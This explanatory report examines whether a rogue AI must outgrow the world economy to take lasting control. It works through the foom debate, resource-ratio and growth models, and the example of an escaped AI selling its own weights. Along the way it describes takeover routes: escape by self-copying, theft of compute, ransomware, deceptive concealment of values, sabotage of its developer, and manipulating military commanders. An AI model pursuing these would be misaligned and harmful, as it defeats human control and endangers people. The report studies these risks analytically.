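# Must an AI Outcompete the Whole World Economy to Take Lasting Control?

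## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system its makers can no longer correct will gain control of the world and keep it. Some economists, and writers who think like them, answer that such a system would first have to become stronger than everybody else. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made this argument most bluntly in March 2023, soon after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He wrote that the scenario they feared requires one small AI venture to become "more powerful than the entire rest of the world put together", including all the other AIs. He granted that this is logically possible but thought it wildly out of line with experience, since new ventures and inventions have nearly always been small compared with the world economy.

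This report defines four terms that people on both sides use loosely. A rogue AI is an AI system, or a set of copies of one, that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and resists correction. The rest of the world means all the states, firms, people and AI systems other than the one attempting takeover. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other means large enough to achieve complete world domination, though whoever has it may never use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. Lasting control means actually keeping control for years despite resistance and competition.

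### The foom debate

The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Hanson shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They spent much of that year arguing about "foom", a rapid rise in which one small AI project becomes more capable than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky expected this rise to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The institute later published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

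Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It plans to put them through many rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart wanted tools for improving tools, and he understood what computers would make possible long before others did. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

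In December Hanson estimated the size of the leap he doubted. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting an AI that could go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, and he guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. When Yudkowsky objected, Hanson explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic product. By that measure, a system that can take over a world of roughly 10¹⁰ people must be roughly 10¹⁰ times as big as one person, which is about 33 doublings. The remaining orders of magnitude come from his assumption that the AI starts out far less capable than a single human.

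Yudkowsky's figures were quite different. He imagined that it would take some number of years to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology (manufacturing with molecular precision), with further growth after that. Hanson was measuring how far the AI was from the size of the whole economy, while Yudkowsky was measuring how far it was from one technology that he thought would settle the matter. Much of the later disagreement is already present in this difference over what to measure.

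Yudkowsky also described three ways the technology might progress. If progress is smooth enough, nobody wins everything, even when competitors share nothing. If it is somewhat steep, a leader who hoards discoveries pulls away through compound growth, but one who trades them remains one power among many. If it has cliffs, whoever makes a certain discovery will be able to take over the world, however freely everyone shared until then. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably the middle case and AI the one with cliffs. Hanson replied that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good additional argument, and that he had yet to hear one.

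Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might take two years and said his argument would still hold if it did. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Hanson described the AI growing in its basement as "outcompeting the entire rest of the world" and compared it with the early industrial powers. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, but its regions needed one another's goods, and other people could copy them. Hanson recorded the motion in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) as the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a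 much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but Hanson concluded almost nothing from the swing. The motion is narrower than the question of takeover because it concerns shares of the world, and a first mover could own a large share without ruling anybody else.

In a piece for Econlib (2013), fellow economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would arrive gradually and in many places at once, with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first. But Caplan thought Hanson took the possibility of superintelligence too seriously.

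Six years after the Jane Street debate, Hanson described the mechanism he doubted in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In this scenario, a small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI. The better AI helps to find several more, while the rest of the world improves much less. Eventually the AI outperforms everyone else combined at one or more key tasks. The task might be innovation or theft, meaning that the AI takes resources from others and stops them from taking any back. Either way, its resources grow until it is in effect more powerful than the whole economy outside it, all within hours to months.

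Hanson argued that society does not ordinarily need to inspect the inner workings of every organisation to be safe from it. People harmed by a rogue firm can sue it or stop dealing with it, bystanders can punish it for breaking social norms, and political coalitions can shut it out. Those checks might fail in the case of foom. In 2023 he added further conditions. The venture has to keep its key innovation from rivals throughout the explosion, and the enlarged system has to manage enormous internal coordination problems. The system also has to be a full agent with its own plans, and its bad intentions have to get past the usual testing and monitoring.

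### Grace, Christiano and Barnett

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who opposes the view, wrote in 2020 that he kept hearing roughly this claim that to take over the world, one entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, it must therefore start with a great deal of power, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An intelligence explosion in one place could produce such growth, but the explosion will more likely spread across many places. Kokotajlo attributed such claims to Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He had earlier paraphrased the view in order to attack it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), where he included the further claim that coalitions will form to counterbalance whoever is in front.

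Their published work only partly supports him. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version will already have transformed the world. Growth will by then be almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as with the more powerful AI. A rogue AI would therefore arrive among near-equals, which supports the second half of Kokotajlo's summary. But this is a thesis about growth, not a rule about what conquest requires. Christiano also warned that a "slow" takeoff might still last only a few years and that people could easily bungle them, and he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

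Grace (2022) comes nearer to the claim about power in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One is that whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they can do in total and how much of it is aimed at taking over. Grace treated this as an open empirical question that the usual argument skips. This is much weaker than saying that a conqueror must be more powerful than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo was reporting what he had heard others say, so people may well have been making the stronger claim in conversation, but Hanson is the one who plainly put it in print.

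Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual. He later conceded in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw.

The fullest recent version is an outline that Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, posted in about 2024 to collect criticism for a planned essay. Barnett rejected the story in which an AI with alien values hides them while it is weak, strikes when it is strong enough, and then remakes the world without constraint. In the story he prefers, the AI may still have alien values and a motive to hide them, but it never reaches the point of striking, because AIs go on trading and compromising under a system of law. He argued that rival AIs of comparable power would stand in the way of a takeover, and that even an AI that could win would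 probably do better by trade. He cited Hanson, Grace and Christiano against the idea that one AI could race ahead of the rest. His point about trade goes beyond anything in Kokotajlo's summary, since it applies even to an AI that is already strong enough to take over.

### The five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Lasting control of the world requires beating everyone who would resist it.
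2. Victory follows resources. The side with more people, money, factories, computers and weapons usually wins.
3. A rogue AI starts with a tiny share of the world's resources.
4. It cannot grow so much faster than everyone else that it closes the gap.
5. The others will resist together, and in time.

If all five hold, a successful takeover by a rogue AI is very unlikely.

A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *A* stand for the rogue AI's resources and *R* for those of the rest of the world, so that *R*/*A* is the resource ratio. Let *f* be the fraction of *R* that actually joins the fight soon enough to matter, and let *k* be the number of units of the defenders' resources that one unit of the AI's can match. Then, very crudely, the AI wins if

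*kA* > *fR*, or equivalently *R*/*A* < *k*/*f*.

Premise 2 means that *k* is not very large. Premises 3 and 4 mean that *R*/*A* starts out huge and stays huge, and premise 5 means that *f* is close to 1. Premise 1 is why the inequality matters, since an AI that could get control without a contest would not need to satisfy it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI uses its resources ten times as well as its opponents do and that only 1% of them, measured by resources, resist in time. Then *k*/*f* is 1,000, and the AI can win against a world with almost a thousand times its resources. Because the effects of skill and disunity multiply, a critic does not have to show that any one premise fails completely, and a defender of the argument cannot rely on the size of the world economy alone.

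Hanson's writing on foom is mostly about premise 4. He tends to assume premise 2, as when he measured the power to take over the world in something like economic product. Kokotajlo objected in 2020 that this is a flawed model of how conquest works, and offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as counterexamples.

### Why the control has to last

Without the word "lasting", the first premise would be false. A small group can do terrible damage to a much larger and stronger society. An AI that released a dangerous pathogen or shut down a country's power grid might kill a great many people without controlling anything a month later. To have lasting control, it would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, put down revolts, and defeat any rival that rebuilt its strength, year after year.

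Hanson touched on this in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, where he compared the advantage that foom would give to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, *if* that team had also had enough other resources to take over the world with it. The condition matters a lot because a weapon can win a battle or force a surrender, but someone must then govern the conquered territory.

Premise 2 is also more plausible for a war that lasts years than for one that lasts days. Surprise can matter a great deal early in a war, but factories matter more as it goes on. Even so, an attack that fails to win control can still do serious harm. An attacker could also win quickly if its first strike removed everyone able to fight back, including other AIs, and left it able to keep itself running. The war would then end before the larger economy could make use of its advantage.

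### What the argument leaves open

Hanson still expects people to lose control of particular AI systems from time to time, much as owners now lose control of companies and governments fall to coups. He also expects a steadier loss of income. Managers and rulers already take some at the expense of the people they are meant to serve, and in 2023 Hanson allowed that AIs in their place might take two or four times as much. He thought this tolerable as long as each venture remained a small part of a rich and growing world.

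The argument does not imply that humans will keep their present share of power, either. Hanson observed in 2017 that every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, and he thought that stopping this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reports Hanson's prediction that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth and that its rulers are unlikely to be much like us. In Barnett's preferred future, humans keep substantial legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth, but may still be fairly powerless next to the AIs around them. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at maybe 10%, which he called low, though it is low mainly by the standards of this debate. He thought a takeover was perhaps much more likely in the very long run.

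## How large is the gap between one rogue AI and the rest of the world?

The resource ratio depends on how much the AI holds and what counts as a resource. Two hypothetical cases give a range. In one, a rogue AI has $100 million, the sum in a well-known example discussed below. In the other, it has $100 billion, about twice what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends.

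### Four measures

| Measure | Rest of the world | Ratio for $100 million | Ratio for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 2026 | $126 trillion a year | 1,260,000 | 1,260 |
| Personal wealth, end of 2025 | $518 trillion | 5,180,000 | 5,180 |
| Military spending, 2025 | $2.89 trillion a year | 28,900 | 29 |
| AI computing capacity, end of 2026 (rough estimate) | 40 million H100-equivalents | 12,000 | 12 |

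Hanson's argument compares the AI with the whole economy, so world output is the natural measure. The figure of $126 trillion comes from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and uses market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises it to $223 trillion and widens the gap by three-quarters. Output is a yearly flow while the AI's money is a stock, so comparing them understates the gap. If the AI's $100 billion earned 10% a year, its income would be $10 billion, and world output would be about 12,600 times as large. However, output overstates what the defenders could use in a fight, since much of it goes on food, housing and health care.

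Wealth is a stock, so it makes a fairer comparison. The totals for four wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* add up to about $518 trillion. They cover 56 markets that UBS estimates hold over 92% of the world's wealth, and they count only what individuals own, which excludes roads, public land and armies. On the other hand, the market value of a city's flats can't be used to defend it, and a war would probably wipe out much of that value.

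Military spending is a closer measure of the ability to fight. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), put the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, of which the United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion. If an AI spent its whole $100 billion on weapons in one year, it would spend about a tenth as much as the United States. Annual spending leaves out everything that armies bought in earlier years, including nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. The world total also combines the budgets of countries that arm against one another, such as the United States, China and Russia. These three are among the five biggest spenders, which together account for 58% of the total.

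Computing capacity matters because an AI needs chips to think and to run copies of itself. In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which suggests about 40 million by the end of 2026. At the same growth rate, the higher starting count of 21.3 million in Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) would suggest about 55 million. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $100 billion would buy about 3.3 million, if that many were for sale. Chip counts don't measure software quality or show how concentrated ownership is. Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

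The ratio ranges from 12 to more than 5 million. With the previous section's invented figures for skill and disunity, an AI could beat a world with almost 1,000 times its resources. The AI with $100 million would still lose on all four measures. The AI with $100 billion would fall a little short on output and well short on wealth, but would win easily if the outcome depended on weapons budgets or chips.

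### How long would catching up take?

A tiny share matters less if it grows quickly. Suppose the AI's resources *A* grow at a yearly rate *g*, and the rest of the world's resources *R* grow at a rate *h*. After *t* years the AI has *A*(1 + *g*)^*t* and the others have *R*(1 + *h*)^*t*. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the time to parity:

*t* = ln(*R*/*A*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)]

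The formula works only if *g* is larger than *h*, and it assumes that both rates stay constant.

The best-known example comes from *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021), a post that Mark Xu wrote from interviews with Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work.) In the example, an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund goes rogue with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's assets. Xu and Shulman wrote that even at twice the fund's yearly growth rate, the employee would take 13 years to catch up.

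Thirteen years is right only if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's, since ln(10,000)/ln 2 is about 13.3. If the fund grows by 5% a year, the employee's wealth would have to grow by 110%. With growth of 10% against 5%, which is what most people would understand by twice the rate, parity takes about 198 years. A commenter called Hoagy noticed the problem and got 189 years by using a relative growth rate of 5%, slightly more than the 4.8% that comes from dividing 1.10 by 1.05. Growing at twice the fund's rate always takes more than 13 years to reach parity, because the employee's relative wealth never quite doubles within a year, however high the two rates are. The correction strengthens the case that Xu and Shulman were about to criticise.

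The same formula works for a rogue AI against the world economy. The IMF expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Taking world output as *R* and that rate as *h*, the times to parity are:

| AI's growth per year | Starting from $100 million | Starting from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 217 years | 110 years |
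| 100% (doubling) | 21 years | 11 years |
| 900% (tenfold) | 6.2 years | 3.1 years |

Starting with a thousand times more money only cuts the time needed to catch up by about half, because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio. The growth rate matters far more. To catch up with the rest of the world within five years, the richer AI would have to grow about 4.3-fold every year and the poorer one about 17-fold.

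Fourfold growth does happen. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about that fast, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. But another five years at that pace would take it from about $40 billion a year to some $41 trillion, a third of this year's world output, so nobody should expect the pace to last without a transformation of the economy. (Whether AI could bring about such an acceleration is the subject of the next section.)

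Hoagy also said that the hedge fund example conflates two ways capital can grow, by earning a return and by taking in more money from other people. Taking in money can make capital grow much faster than doubling every year, and Hoagy gave the asset manager BlackRock as an example. Anthropic has likewise grown on money from customers and investors. A rogue AI would need something to offer them to grow this way.

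### What could a rogue AI sell?

Xu and Shulman argue that a rogue AI could sell itself. They give the example of a hedge fund employee who leaves knowing the fund's secret trading strategies. Counting only money, the employee takes 0.01% of the fund's value, but with that knowledge the share is perhaps 10%, and the employee can sell the knowledge to other funds.

In their AI version, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Alpha seems to have between 100 and a million times more resources than Alice. But Alice consists of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it has taken a copy of Alpha's most valuable asset. A rival company, Beta, might want to buy that copy.

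They estimated the price from four assumptions:

- Training Alice cost $1 trillion.
- A monopoly on selling Alice's services is worth one to three times that.
- Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits.
- Beta captures between 10% and 50% of the market.

The low end is $1 trillion × ½ × 10%, or $50 billion. The high end is $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion. Xu and Shulman gave the high end as $1.5 trillion, which is what one gets by forgetting to halve the profits, although they did halve them for the low end.

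Even the corrected range would greatly narrow the gap between Alice and the world economy. World output is about 2,500 times as large as $50 billion and about 170 times as large as $750 billion. Alice would still be far from parity, but much closer than a million to one.

This estimate depends heavily on the trillion-dollar training cost. The whole industry's spending on AI equipment and buildings is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic spent a full year's computing budget, about $40 billion, on a single model, the same calculation would value that model's weights at $2 billion to $30 billion.

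Xu and Shulman describe a future in which investors see AGI coming. They quote Christiano's point that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody else could have made a fortune six months earlier by raising half as much to train a slightly weaker one. Investors would therefore bid up chip prices and researchers' pay until a developer could hope for a threefold return but not a thirtyfold one. Most economic activity would soon involve AGI, so the market for models like Alice would be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and Alice's weights would be worth a fair part of that market.

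This is a clever use of gradual progress, which Christiano and Hanson both treat as a reason to expect no single winner. According to this argument, a rogue AI will start out rich if progress is gradual. But gradual progress also means that Beta, or some other company, will have a model nearly as good as Alice by the time Alice escapes, so Beta will not pay hundreds of billions of dollars for a slightly better one.

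### Would the price hold up?

In a comment on the post, Ben Pace doubted that a second seller would only halve the profits. Two companies with the same product can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works in practice, and that serving an extra customer costs a software company very little. If competition destroyed 90% of the profits, with the other assumptions unchanged, Alice's weights would be worth $10 billion to $150 billion.

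The market already looks more like Pace's picture than a monopoly. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that in March the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. With 22 points between first and fourth place, the leader would win only about 53% of votes against the fourth-placed model. But a shortage of AI chips keeps prices up. Demand still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI notes. A company that lacks the chips to serve more customers has little reason to cut its prices to attract them.

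The buyer also faces legal problems. Xu and Shulman allowed for this when they gave Beta as little as 10% of the market, citing enforcement against pirated software, customers' loyalty to Alpha and distrust of a rogue AI. They also suggested that Beta might be in a country where export controls keep Alpha's products out, or might own robots or chip factories that make Alice more useful. But the companies with the most chips to run Alice are American, so Alpha could sue them. A buyer beyond the reach of American courts may have far less capacity. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

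Alice could also sell the same weights to Beta's competitors next week, and Beta could hardly sue. A sensible buyer would offer less because of that risk, and even less because the AI has already betrayed one owner.

Any given model also loses its edge quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

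Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, which is when Alice would be trying to sell. They drop by 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggested that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology lower the price. If the value of Alice's weights fell at the early rate, a sale that took six months to arrange would bring in about 12% of the original price.

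That is probably too pessimistic. People buy more when prices fall, and some of the savings would come from better hardware, which would also make Alice cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye also acknowledged that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, which would leave a third to nearly half of the value after six months.

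Models that anyone can download catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best ones that can run on a home computer trail the leading models by a year or less. But the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the leading developers' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability, so the free ones threaten those developers less than one might think. That helps Alpha, which can go on training successors to Alice. Beta would have only a copy of one old model unless it had the chips to improve on it.

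A price of $750 billion therefore looks very unlikely in a market like today's, and a few billion dollars looks more plausible. The price could be much higher if Alice were far ahead of every other model and sold itself quickly. But then Alice would already have the kind of lead that Hanson doubts, and the sale would not explain how Alice got that lead.

Alice could instead keep its weights and earn money by working. A commenter called Pattern noted that the rogue employee could start a new fund, and that an AI could also make money illegally by breaking into computers, encrypting people's data and charging them to unlock it. Alice would still need chips to run on, and falling prices would reduce its legal earnings too.

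A sale might give Alice something more valuable than money. Beta would be running copies of Alice on its own chips. If those copies shared Alice's goals, Alice would gain a foothold inside a second company, and this would not appear in Alice's bank balance.

### Is "resources" the wrong unit?

Donald Hobson made a more basic objection in the comments. Comparing resources assumes that each side owns a definite amount, can add to it only slowly by reinvesting, and can withstand sabotage by anyone much poorer. Hobson thought these assumptions were plainly untrue, since people steal money and subvert companies so that assets nominally under one person's control benefit another. Hobson's example was a carefully worded message that leads military commanders to fire their nuclear weapons where the AI wants, while believing the idea was their own.

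Theft changes the ratio very differently from growth, because it also reduces what everyone else has. If the AI takes an amount *x* from them, the ratio falls from *R*/*A* to (*R* − *x*)/(*A* + *x*). Taking resources worth 1% of world output would lower the ratio to about 99 if the AI began with $100 million and about 92 if it began with $100 billion, so its starting wealth would hardly matter.

The jump could be even larger for computing. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, out of a world total of 15 to 21 million at the end of 2025. If a rogue AI gained free use of that many of its developer's chips, the rest of the world would have roughly 8 to 12 times as much computing power as the AI, which would not have had to buy anything.

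Kokotajlo agreed with Hobson and cited the conquistadors, discussed in a later section. He added that Alpha's own copy of Alice might refuse to work or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and that Alpha might be unable to fix this with any amount of money. In that case, an enemy would control part of Alpha's wealth from the start. He also thought the two sides need different things to win, since Alice might gain by causing a catastrophe that destroyed other people's resources. But he conceded that Alpha might be better able to get the government to launch physical strikes.

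The ratio is still useful. Hanson counted theft among the ways an AI might outgrow the world, and his doubt applies to theft too, because a newcomer would have to be better at stealing than everyone else is at guarding, and the guards have more money, more staff and AIs of their own. Stolen resources are also harder to keep than earned ones. Banks can freeze an account once they notice the theft, and an AI that has taken over a data centre can keep using it only while somebody supplies the electricity.

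## Could one AI project or country outgrow everyone else?

The catch-up formula in the previous section held both growth rates constant. In a foom, the AI's growth rate would keep rising, and premise 4 could fail. Whether that would happen depends on how quickly others can copy what the leader does, and on what happens to a lead when growth speeds up for everyone.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

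Hanson asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few large steps or many small ones. If the steps are small, a project that hides its latest discovery is only one small step ahead. He gave two examples of fairly smooth progress in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations. The performance of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the largest jumps made up little of the total gain. He agreed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but he thought it was in line with earlier lumps in seventy years of computing.

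Hanson's view is most plausible when small improvements come from many different people, so that nobody can keep most of them. But a company with enough AI researchers might make thousands of small improvements in-house and share none of them. Its lead would then grow without any single big discovery.

His historical argument is stronger. In 2023 he counted three great accelerations in the past: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He granted that each probably came from one underlying innovation, but large parts of the existing world took off together each time. Britain, the first country to industrialise, went from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900, according to figures that the AI researcher Tom Davidson uses for a different purpose below. Even after this enormous success, 92% of output was somewhere else. (Britain also ruled a far larger empire than that share would suggest,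 so output is an imperfect guide to power.)

Hanson does expect another acceleration, probably caused by AI. In the same 2023 essay, he predicted a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards, the world economy might double every few months instead of about every fifteen years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI's behaviour had gone wrong.

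### How fast is AI improving?

The start of that transition now looks much closer than Hanson thought in 2019, when he put human-level AI at least a century away. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress for the evaluation group METR. They estimated the length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Two more years at that pace would bring them to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

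The trend itself seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The task lengths were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

But benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

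So METR's doubling time does not refute Hanson's decade, because he was talking about the whole economy, which is still growing at about 3% a year. The doubling time matters more inside the leading companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Testers might then have to catch problems during a year or two of very fast change, even if the wider economy takes a decade to follow.

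Faster research need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and that research produces still better AI. The first stage turned out much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain because experiments need chips, and extra labour is of little use if chips run short. Davidson thinks a rough doubling of the pace without such a shortage rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. He now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before but still far from inevitable. If chips become the bottleneck, a rogue system with few of them will fall behind the companies that own millions.

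### What accelerating growth does to a lead

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one keeps the same relative lead for ever. That changes if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is

d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*²

where *Y* is output and *t* is time. Dividing both sides by *Y* shows that the growth rate equals *Y* itself, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ follows the path

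*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *Y*₀*t*).

Here is what happens to a leader that starts at 1 and a follower that starts at 0.5:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio if both grow exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 2 |

The follower never shrinks. It reaches every size exactly one unit of time after the leader does, but the leader can grow enormously in that time. The equation makes the leader's output infinite at time 1, so it must stop holding before then, when growth runs into physical limits. A real leader might reach 11 times the follower's output but never get near 101 times.

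Accelerating growth therefore favours whoever starts large, which puts a small escaped system at a disadvantage. In the previous section, world output was 1,260 times as large as the resources of an AI with $100 billion. If the rest of the world starts at 1 and the AI at 1/1,260, then by time 0.99 the rest of the world has grown a hundredfold, the AI has grown by less than 0.1%, and the ratio between them has risen to about 126,000.

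The AI could still win if it were much better at turning resources into growth. Suppose each side grows according to d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*², with its own value of *c*. The side that starts with the larger *cY* eventually outgrows the other, so the AI would need a *c* more than 1,260 times as large as everyone else's. (With steady exponential growth, any lasting advantage in the growth rate is eventually enough.) Believers in foom in effect claim that an AI able to redesign itself would have an enormous *c*. Hanson's evidence about past innovations counts against that claim, though none of those innovations could do research.

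A misaligned system inside the leading project or country is in a much better position, because it could wait while its host outgrows everyone else and then gain the whole lead at once by taking control of the host. The third premise, that a rogue AI starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, would be true when such a system was first trained but could be badly wrong a few years later.

### Could a country do it?

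Davidson applied this kind of growth to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asked whether a leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing, without attacking anyone. He called his conclusions tentative and gave two arguments.

The first is that AGI would make growth accelerate. With AGI and capable robots, a country could use its extra output to build more workers, which it cannot do now. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson acknowledged that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. If it happens, though, a modest lead could become overwhelming. He imagined one country whose economy is 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. Suppose growth then speeds up in both countries, with the smaller economy following the same path 14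 years behind. Once both are doubling their output every two years, the 14-year lead will amount to seven doublings, and the larger economy will be 128 times the size of the smaller one.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To prevent this, a leader would have to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thought the United States could plausibly reach that share. If AI multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, as industrialisation did for Britain, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the world total. But Britain took four centuries and started from 1%, and multiplying a tiny share by eight is much easier than turning a quarter of the world economy into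 nearly three-quarters.

A bloc could also start with more than half. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, and the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone stayed out.

No country can make everything it needs, either. Davidson's example is chips, whose supply chain runs through many countries. If trade stopped suddenly, the United States would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But if every country's output fell to a third of its former level for a while, as he supposed it might, a leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could threaten to stop trading unless it got better terms, or it might separate from the others gradually. A few weeks or months of slower growth may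 seem minor if output is soon doubling every year.

Davidson took the copying of technology more seriously. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Davidson thought even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

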